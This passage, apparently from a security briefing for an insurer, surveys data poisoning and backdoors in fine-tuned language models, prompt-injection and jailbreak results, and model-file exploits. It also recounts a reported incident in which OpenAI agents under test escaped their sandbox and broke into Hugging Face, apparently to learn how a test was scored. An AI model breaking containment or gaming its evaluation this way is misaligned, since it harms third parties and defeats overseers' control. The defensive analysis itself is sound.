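The figure of 250 does not apply directly to fine-tuning. Those models were trained from scratch, and the backdoor only broke their output. The insurer trains a small adapter on a finished model, and a fluent letter with the wrong sum in it would be a greater risk to the firm than broken output.

Souly and colleagues therefore ran separate fine-tuning experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three Latin-sounding words followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the result. For a training set of *n* examples, of which *k* are poisoned, they fitted the formula

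success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86ᵏ).

Under this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate on a training set 100 times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, to answer in German after the trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, this worked more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In sets of 1,000, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. A firm therefore can't assume that fewer than 50 poisoned examples are harmless, because fewer may be enough at the learning rate it uses.

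These experiments covered a narrow range of backdoors, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more examples. They did not test an attack through a realistic training process from start to finish, and they say that how feasible it is to poison fine-tuning data in practice is less well studied. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A backdoor that made a model approve fraudulent claims would not be low-stakes, and it may need a different number of examples.

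Other researchers have found that a similar number of poisoned examples can make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse such requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the models comply more than 90% of the time when the prompt included the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games."

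### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when Michael's name appeared, and never when it did not. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

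Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose that training fits the rule

trait = *a* × task + *b* × trigger,

where the task and trigger are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the poisoned lists both are always present, so the data establish only that *a* + *b* = 1, and training tends to give most of the credit to the task. The clean lists have the task without the trigger or the trait, which pushes *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1. The model then responds to the trigger on any subject.

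The number lists work only if the poisoned text comes from a copy of the same base model, which matters to firms that have one model write training examples for another. But the effect also appeared without any such text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 examples whose answers were outdated American bird names, again with Michael as the trigger, and at most 10% of its answers sounded like the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised that share to 71.9%.

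A firm might test a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then mix it with its own data. In these experiments, examples with the same format and task but without the trigger strengthened the poison. The insurer's routine letters would be examples of this kind.

### Whether later training removes it

Later training often weakens a planted backdoor, especially if it teaches the correct response to the same kind of request. Souly and colleagues further trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on examples of German questions answered in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. Sanderson and colleagues trained their poisoned models on clean ratings that favoured harmless answers, and the success rate fell to nearly zero.

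That apparent fix failed when the ratings were poisoned too. In the smallest model Sanderson and colleagues tested, the attack almost always succeeded with one common training method when 0.5% of the refusals were poisoned and 1% of the ratings were reversed. With another method, reversing 5% of the ratings had little effect by itself but reactivated a backdoor from the earlier stage. A firm that checks its examples and its ratings separately could wrongly judge both to be safe.

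Other backdoors have survived clean training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the web text used to train models from scratch, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The backdoor was designed to make the agents download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained the word "anthropic". The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

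Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as a technical note about what happens at a certain path, gave the 92.7% result, while sample conversations gave 3.2%. Firms that train on internal wikis therefore have a reason to check pages that lay down rules, although Hu and colleagues tested only training from scratch. Their attack was also far weaker with less poison. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, it worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. The 250-document result is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could plant a harmful action that lasts.

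Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. Fine-tuning cut the brand bias in their largest model from 19 percentage points to 2.6, and removed proportionally less of it in smaller models. The difference may arise because ordinary training examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct the backdoor. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security also describes a backdoor that remained highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

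The insurer should not count on later training, because it trains each new adapter on both old and new letters. Any poisoned letters in the folder stay in the training data for every new adapter until the team finds and deletes them.

### Reports of real attacks

Adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ, issued with allied agencies. The guidance also cites 2025 research that found several organisations had been victims. It doesn't name the organisations or their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were language models, how the attackers got in, or what harm they did. A firm that discovered its training data had been poisoned would have little reason to disclose it.

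### Managing the training data

The main defence is to control what enters the training set and keep records good enough to undo a mistake. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends recording where data came from and every later change. The record should be append-only, so that nobody can quietly rewrite old entries, and each person who revises the data should digitally sign the revision. For every letter, the insurer would record the claim, the handler, the date and any edits. If it later caught a garage committing fraud, it could find every training example that mentioned that garage. But a signature only identifies who made a change, so a dishonest handler's letters would still have valid records.

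If the team records a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each version of the training set, it can detect changes made after collection, in the shared folder or on the rented GPUs. The hashes would not reveal poisoned data that was already in the letters or, as NCSC-NZ warns, in a public dataset before it was published.

The insurer should also separate permission to read the training folder from permission to add to it. The NSA guidance says user feedback should meet the same security standards as other training data, which would mean keeping customers' ratings out until someone has checked them. Limiting how many examples can mention any one garage would make the invoice scheme harder. A similar limit would not work for handlers, because each writes hundreds of letters, but a second person could approve corrections that change the amount paid. Two colluding employees, or one intruder with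 both logins, would still get past that check.

Data from outside the firm needs more caution. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that datasets from public websites can increase supply-chain risks. NCSC-NZ recommends holding outside data on an isolated system and scanning it before use, which also helps protect against datasets that run code when loaded. The scans are likely to find malware and crudely poisoned data, but not number lists like those in the Michael experiment.

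Reading a random sample is less effective than it sounds. Suppose that 60 of the insurer's 200,000 letters are poisoned and the team reads 1,000. Its chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 60/200,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

The team would have to read nearly 10,000 letters for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it, which is hard because a letter that accepts a claim looks routine. The team would do better to look for patterns across many letters, such as a phrase that nearly always comes with an unusually high payment. This could expose a trigger that is a fixed phrase, but would probably miss one based on tone.

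Held-out tests, which use letters kept out of training, catch general damage and sometimes bias, but they are as likely to miss a backdoor planted through poisoned data as one that came with the base model. NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. The insurer could train one adapter on everything and another on everything except a particular supplier's data, then compare their responses to real prompts from that supplier. Both adapters would still train on the clean letters, which avoids the mistake of testing a purchased dataset alone. This method requires an extra training run for each source, and it won't expose poison that came through several sources at once.

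If the team finds poison, it needs an earlier adapter to return to while it trains a new one, so it should store each adapter with the exact version of the data it was trained on. Going back one version won't help if the poison arrived two years ago, so the team also needs records that show which version was the last clean one. Old versions of the data contain customers' letters, which the insurer may have to delete on request. The NSA guidance recommends append-only storage but acknowledges that firms may need to delete older material. The insurer could delete a letter and keep the signed record of what it removed.

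## What weaknesses does a base model pass on, and does fine-tuning add more?

A firm that downloads an open-weight model inherits its weaknesses, which can exist without anyone having planted them. These models differ widely in how easily an attacker can make them misbehave. Fine-tuning can add more weaknesses, even if every training example is harmless, because it may weaken the effect of the model's earlier training to refuse dangerous requests.

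Researchers test for two kinds of attack, hijacking and jailbreaks. Hijacking is prompt injection against an agent, in which a third party puts hostile text in something the model reads, such as a claimant's letter to the insurer. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. Anyone with an account can attempt a jailbreak through the insurer's customer chat window.

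### Resistance to hijacking

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look for other evidence. But gpt-oss is open-weight, like the DeepSeek models, so the comparison was not simply between open and closed models.

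A newer Chinese model did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave each model tools for handling invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid instructions in this material. For each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places, they tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set, then measured the best one on separate examples. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

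CAISI also used software that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones. The test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. CAISI ran the closed models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on, and added none to the open-weight models. A firm choosing between renting a model and hosting one faces the same difference, but the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

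A public contest came closer to testing the models alone, because the organisers asked suppliers to turn off their external filters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT families, but the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is closed. A model's performance on difficult science questions was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attack.

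Anthropic, whose model did best, proposed the contest and advised on its design. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it less likely that people went easier on one company's model.

These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

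If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 39% at *p* = 0.5% and 99% at *p* = 4.8%. Real attempts are not independent, and the contestants could see the whole conversation before attacking, which a claimant could not. But anyone who learns which open-weight model the insurer uses can download it and practise without leaving a trace in the insurer's logs.

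After the contest, the researchers ran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks again, on these models among others:

| Model | Weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning first | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning first | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

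The ranking is somewhat unfair to models that were often broken in the contest, because more of the attacks came from successful attempts against them. Even so, the drop in attack success from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro suggests that a developer can make a model considerably more resistant between versions.

Attacks that beat a strong model usually beat weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same pattern. An attack developed against a leading commercial assistant may therefore work unchanged on the insurer's model.

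All these results go out of date quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the contest now runs regularly, with rounds in June, July and August 2026. A firm choosing a base model should look for results on the exact version it plans to use.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

In the same 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI applied a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. More recent open-weight models vary widely. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them with 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the requests were disguised. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models,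 while three of the larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

The researchers could not tell whether a model improves under attack because it recognises jailbreaks, because it fails to understand the disguised request, or because the judge makes mistakes. Gemma 4 31B is closest in size to the insurer's 30-billion-parameter model, so the poor average for smaller models may not apply to the insurer.

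Safe answers to plain requests were a poor predictor of safe answers under attack. For violent crimes, unsafe answers rose from 1.56% on plain requests to 16.67% under attack, the largest increase of any category. Role-play and ready-made templates were the most effective techniques, drawing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and small changes of wording did so 12% to 15% of the time.

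The benchmark's exact percentages are not very reliable. Language models judged the answers, and when the researchers checked these judges against people, the judges had marked 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. At those error rates, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would be rated unsafe on 37.9% of its answers, about twice the reported average. The check must therefore have used answers that were harder to judge than those in the benchmark, and the judges' error rate on the benchmark itself is unknown. The researchers consider the scores good enough for ranking models but not for precise estimates.

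Models can also refuse a request in one form and carry it out in another. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when they were combined with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building software exploits and had no malicious wording. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also helped with such work, and CAISI found it more capable than GLM-5.2 at these tasks. An intruder who gained access to a model like this inside the insurer's network could use it to attack other systems there.

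None of these tests covers someone who can change the weights. CAISI points out that whoever hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so those refusals offer no protection against a dishonest administrator.

### Political topics and insecure code

Some weaknesses are more common in certain contexts. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary conditions, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line might have taught it to associate topics such as Tibet with bad behaviour in general. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this.

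The explanation is speculative, and the finding concerns a model from January 2025. The Tibet prompt also changed both the place and the type of system, so the harder type of system could explain part of the increase. CrowdStrike also sells protection against security flaws. For most firms the 19% matters more than the increase, because code from such a model needs checking whatever the topic.

Language can have a similar effect. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. If the insurer serves customers in several languages, testing only in English could miss behaviour that some of them will see.

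### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, after it has acquired most of its abilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights only to reduce the training loss on the firm's examples. If the insurer's examples contain only case notes and letters, the loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse, so training can change the weights behind refusals whenever that helps the model write better letters.

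Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised its rate of harmful answers from about 5% to 32%. For a small Llama 2 model, the rate rose from under 1% to 16%. The effect persists in newer models. In tests for *RefusalGuard* (2026), training an adapter on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of a Llama 3.1 and a Gemma 2 model, though less than training on harmful data did. Using an adapter therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe, even though it leaves the base weights unchanged. Li and colleagues also found, in a survey of fine-tuning security, that entirely harmless examples could compromise models trained to follow instructions.

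The size of the effect depends on the model and the data, so no single figure applies to every firm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. Some refused less after training and others did not. Where refusals did weaken, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A very simple classifier could detect the difference by calculating

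score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is a list of numbers describing the internal activity, *w* gives a weight to each of those numbers, and *b* sets the cut-off. The information was still there, but it no longer led reliably to a refusal.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, arguing that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that makes a model refuse requests it recognises as harmful. This would explain why refusals disappear so easily and why they are so easy to restore, since the model doesn't have to relearn what is harmful.

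Researchers disagree about which harmless examples make a fine-tuned model less safe. In studies from 2024 to 2026, they have variously blamed examples that resemble harmful ones, unusual examples, how similar the firm's data is to the original safety data, and general instructions rather than examples of one specific task. The last explanation is mildly reassuring for the insurer, which trains on a single task, but the first is less so because claims files describe arson, assaults and how burglars got past alarms.

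*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewords harmless requests so that a model tends to refuse them, trains the model to answer them, and studies when this new willingness carries over to harmful requests. The insurer could train its model this way by accident. If the base model refuses to draft a letter about a house fire because the notes explain how someone started it, the training examples will teach it to stop refusing.

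A model can also start refusing more harmless requests, which Li and colleagues count as another form of drift. Handlers would notice this much sooner than a loss of refusals, because it would interrupt their work.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow kind of bad example can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then sometimes praised violence, gave dangerous advice or said AI should rule humans, although the training data contained nothing on those subjects.

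The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original never did. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The rate was also lower for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model close in size to the insurer's.

The apparent intention behind the examples made a large difference. When the researchers kept the insecure code but had users request it for a security class, the broader bad behaviour did not appear. From the original examples, the model seems to have learned what kind of assistant would deceive a user, as well as how to write bad code.

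Later work supports this explanation. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that misaligned models had patterns of internal activity corresponding to a "toxic persona", and that strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how badly the models behaved. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, even in models with as few as 500 million weights. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

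Ordinary claims letters are very different from these datasets. The insurer would have more reason to worry if many of its old letters had misled customers about what their policies covered, because the model might learn to deceive people more generally. Removing such letters is sensible anyway, so that the model does not copy them.

### Which remedies help

The most direct remedy is to mix safety examples into the training data, so that training again rewards refusals. The insurer could add dangerous requests paired with refusals, including requests specific to its business, such as a customer asking how to stage an accident. It should also add harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with proper answers, or the model may learn to refuse every letter about a fire. The examples can't cover every wording, so a model that refuses the requests it saw in training may still comply with a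 differently worded one. Anyone who can tamper with the safety examples can also use them to plant a backdoor.

A second approach limits how far training can move the model from where it started. In its simplest form, the software reduces

*L*(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where *L*(θ) is the training loss with weights θ, θ₀ stands for the original weights, and λ sets the price of moving away from them. A high λ protects old behaviour but also stops the model from learning the new task well. *RefusalGuard* instead protects the parts of the model's internal activity that are involved in refusals. In the mathematics experiment, it preserved safety much better than ordinary adapter training and stayed competitive on the mathematics itself. Such methods need more expertise than mixing in examples, and Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning seldom worked against attacks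 at another.

Fine-tuning doesn't alter filters that sit outside the model. A separate classifier can check each request and each answer, as it does for many rented models. The insurer could also send customers' messages to the unchanged base model first and stop if that model refuses. But a filter can only check the text it is given, so it may catch a request for bomb-making instructions and still pass a letter that quotes the wrong settlement figure because of a claimant's hidden instruction.

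Even with these remedies, the team needs to test the model again after every training run. The insurer retrains every three months, and a new batch of letters could weaken refusals that the previous batch left intact. The team should put the same questions to the base model, the current adapter and the new adapter, with the standing instructions and tools that each will have in use. One set of questions should contain harmful requests, both plain and disguised. A second should contain difficult but legitimate claims, to catch needless refusals, and a third should contain letters with hidden instructions.

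The question sets have to be fairly large. If the model gives no unsafe answers to 100 questions, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 questions and no failures, the upper limit is about 1%. The team should keep some questions out of the safety training, since a model may pass only because it has seen them. Automated judges can sort the answers first, but they make enough errors that a person should read the answers that determine whether to release the new adapter.

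### What this means for the insurer

The harm a weakness can do depends on who can reach the model and what it is allowed to do. The customer chat window is open to strangers, so resistance to jailbreaks matters most there. If the chat runs on the base model without the adapter, retraining on letters cannot weaken its refusals, but it has only the base model's own protection. The insurer should put filters around it and give it access only to the customer's own claim. A successful jailbreak would then probably cause embarrassment or a false promise about cover, and would not expose other people's files.

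Handlers have little reason to jailbreak the model, but they feed it letters from people who may want to hijack it. The adapter also runs here, so any damage from fine-tuning shows up here. If the model can only read one claim file and write a draft, a hijacker can distort the draft or leak something from that file. If it could also approve payments, even the 0.5% attack success rate against the best model in the contest would be too high, because a claimant can send more than one letter.

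The lawyers are the least likely to attack the model, but they are also the most exposed to subtly bad advice. Testing the model with harmful requests won't detect such advice, so the insurer also needs lawyers to check a sample of the model's answers on past disputes after each training run.

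## What do the surrounding software and suppliers add?

Surrounding software and suppliers add the risks that have done the most visible damage so far. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, and criminals used poisoned releases of LiteLLM, a popular package that connects applications to language models, to steal passwords and access keys. By contrast, no named firm has publicly confirmed a poisoned training set or a backdoored base model.

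To load and run a model's weights, the insurer's engineers need Python, a library called PyTorch that does the arithmetic, Hugging Face's loading software, GPU drivers and an inference server. Each of these installs further packages written by people the insurer didn't choose. The data team adds tools for cleaning the letters, and the cloud company and any outside contractors run their own software. Together these make up the model's software supply chain. An attacker who controls one piece usually gets the same access as the program that uses it, and at the insurer that program may be able to read 200,000 claims letters.

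### Model files that run code

For years, developers mostly saved PyTorch models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, including which functions to call and with what inputs. Normally, these instructions rebuild tables of weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file.

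If an engineer on the build machine loads a file that contains an attacker's code, that code can read whatever the engineer can, including the login details for the rented GPUs. Testing the model's answers comes too late to prevent this, because the attack happens before anyone asks the model a question.

Hugging Face's Safetensors format removes this danger because its files have no place for instructions. A file starts with a number giving the length of a header. The header lists each table's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. The loader checks that each table's size matches its shape and number type. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must take up 33,554,432 bytes. The loader then copies the numbers into memory without calling any functions named in the file.

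A model repository can contain unsafe code even if its weights file is safe. Some repositories include their own Python programs, usually because the model has a new design that the standard software can't run. Hugging Face's loading library runs these programs only if the user sets an option called "trust remote code", but engineers often copy that setting from a model's instructions without reading the programs. The attack by Li, Zhou and colleagues that stole secrets during fine-tuning used this kind of code. Safetensors also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

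Chat templates have caused a similar problem. GGUF files contain no pickle instructions, but they can include a chat template. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running such files, processed templates without restricting what they could do, so a malicious template could run any code on the machine. The developers fixed this by limiting the operations that templates can perform.

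### What file scanners have missed

Hugging Face and many firms check pickle files with PickleScan, a program that lists the functions a file would call and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. To be reliable, it has to recognise every dangerous function and read the file the same way as the software that will load it, but attackers have found cases where it fails to do each of these.

In an attack known as nullifAI, the attacker got a malicious model past PickleScan by compressing it with 7z instead of the usual ZIP format. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) dates the attack to May 2026, but the security company ReversingLabs had described it in February 2025. The files ReversingLabs described were also deliberately broken. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones near the start ran before Python reached the damaged part and reported an error.

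In December 2025 the software company JFrog published three more ways to bypass PickleScan. In one, the scanner stopped checking an archive because it had a faulty checksum, but PyTorch still loaded the model. The developers have fixed these flaws, but a clean scan still shows only that the scanner detected nothing malicious.

Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked calls to functions outside a short approved list when loading weights. The setting was previously optional, and researchers found that attackers could bypass it in older versions. The insurer should therefore accept only safetensors files, keep PyTorch up to date, and do any unavoidable conversion from pickle on a machine with no passwords and no network connection.

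None of this helps if someone deliberately runs a malicious program because they think it is genuine. In spring 2026 a repository posing as an OpenAI project called "Privacy Filter" reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. It supposedly removed private information from datasets before training, which the insurer's data team needs to do, but it installed malware that steals login details. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company HiddenLayer that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran it in less than two days. Probably fewer people ran it, because download counts include automated requests and attackers can inflate them to climb the rankings.

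### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

Datasets can carry attacks too. Hugging Face's servers open datasets that users upload and convert them into a form that visitors can browse. In July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited this process to give access to the company's internal systems.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. The disclosure described two ways of running code. But according to extracts from the timeline in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), only one of the two ran code, while the other read files.

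The intruder first tried to make the server fetch credentials from an internal cloud address. Elastic explains that this failed because the server checked web addresses against an approved list. The intruder then turned to HDF5, a file format for large tables of data that lets a dataset keep its numbers in a separate file. The malicious dataset listed files on the server itself as the place where its numbers were stored. The approved list covered remote sites but not local files, so the server opened these files and returned their contents as if they were data. This gave the intruder the server's passwords and access tokens, and the source code of the program that processed datasets.

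The second route used Jinja2, a template language also used for chat templates. A template normally fills in blanks, such as a file name. The intruder put an expression in the dataset's configuration that reached Python's function for running code. When the server evaluated the expression, the intruder could run any program with the server's permissions.

From there, the intruder advanced mostly through ordinary mistakes in the company's set-up. Hugging Face runs its software on Kubernetes, which distributes programs over groups of machines called clusters. The intruder took full control of one machine and collected cloud and cluster credentials. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, one stolen credential then gave administrator access to several clusters at once, because somebody had mistakenly put a shared account in the most powerful user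 group. The intruder went from running code in one place to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Hugging Face at first reported more than 17,000 recorded events, and its reconstruction later reached 17,613. Noze gives the daily counts:

| Date in July | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment, setting up communications |
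| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Taking over machines and clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network, reaching source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, clean-up |

Most of these actions failed. The company considers the individual weaknesses familiar and thinks a skilled person could also have found them. Unlike a person, the intruder could try thousands of possibilities over a long weekend and return to earlier leads when something blocked it.

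### OpenAI's agents

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it knew that an AI agent system had carried it out but not which model the system used. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for an internal test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

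OpenAI was slow to realise this. According to Willison's account, it contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them in the attack.

The test, ExploitGym, requires agents to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had broken in to cheat, having worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the actions as unintended and attributes much of the activity to the unreleased model.

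OpenAI had cut the agents' test machines off from the internet but let them install packages through Artifactory, a product that stores copies of software packages and fetches new ones. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They then took over a poorly protected system at another company and attacked Hugging Face from there. Firms often install a package store like this as a security measure, and the insurer might do the same. It should patch and monitor the store as it would any other system connected to the internet.

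### Were the public models safe?

Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to contain ExploitGym and related challenges and solutions. The agents also read some records of search queries.

Noze reports that the agents obtained permission to change Hugging Face's source code and opened a proposed change to see how the company's automated checks would react. Hugging Face reviewed its code and found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched the expected fingerprints. An attacker who wanted to spread malware, rather than pass a test, might have made more use of that access.

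The evidence comes mainly from the victim, though the timeline is detailed enough for other specialists to check parts of it. The insurer can check its base model itself by downloading it again and comparing the new copy with a fingerprint recorded before 9 July.

### What would have stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face has made the most direct fix, which was to stop datasets from opening local files or running code. The insurer should apply the same rule to its own data tools. If its retrieval system opens invoices and expert reports from outside the firm, the program that reads them should run in an isolated environment with no passwords and no access to other files.

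Blocking access to the cloud's metadata service would have removed another step. This service gives programs on a rented machine credentials for other cloud services, and Hugging Face's dataset software could reach it. The company blocked that access across the cluster after the incident.

The stolen credentials also lasted too long and gave access to too much. The agents read a store containing 136 keys, according to Tailscale, the networking company whose product Hugging Face used to connect its machines. With one of those keys, they added 181 of their own machines to Hugging Face's private network. Tailscale acknowledges that its product should have prevented this. It recommends credentials that expire quickly, or a separate service that makes requests on a program's behalf so the program never holds the key. Tailscale sells such a service, but Hugging Face also recommends short-lived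 credentials. In the extracts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company also recommends narrower access, a blocked metadata service and faster detection.

Several security tools raised alerts, but noze explains that nobody connected them in time because the system had not marked them as serious enough. The agents also disguised the data they sent out through ordinary public websites, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

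The investigation gave firms a reason to keep a model ready that they can run themselves. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

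### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets an application send requests to many different models in the same format. The insurer might use it to send routine questions to its own model and difficult ones to a rented model. Many other AI packages install it automatically, so a firm can end up with it without choosing it.

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published two poisoned releases of LiteLLM. The group had already attacked several other projects, including Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws, according to Datadog Security Labs. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they built a new version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains what probably happened next:

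1. The compromised scanner ran inside LiteLLM's build system, where it could reach the project's credentials.
2. The attackers obtained a credential for publishing on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes.
3. They uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.
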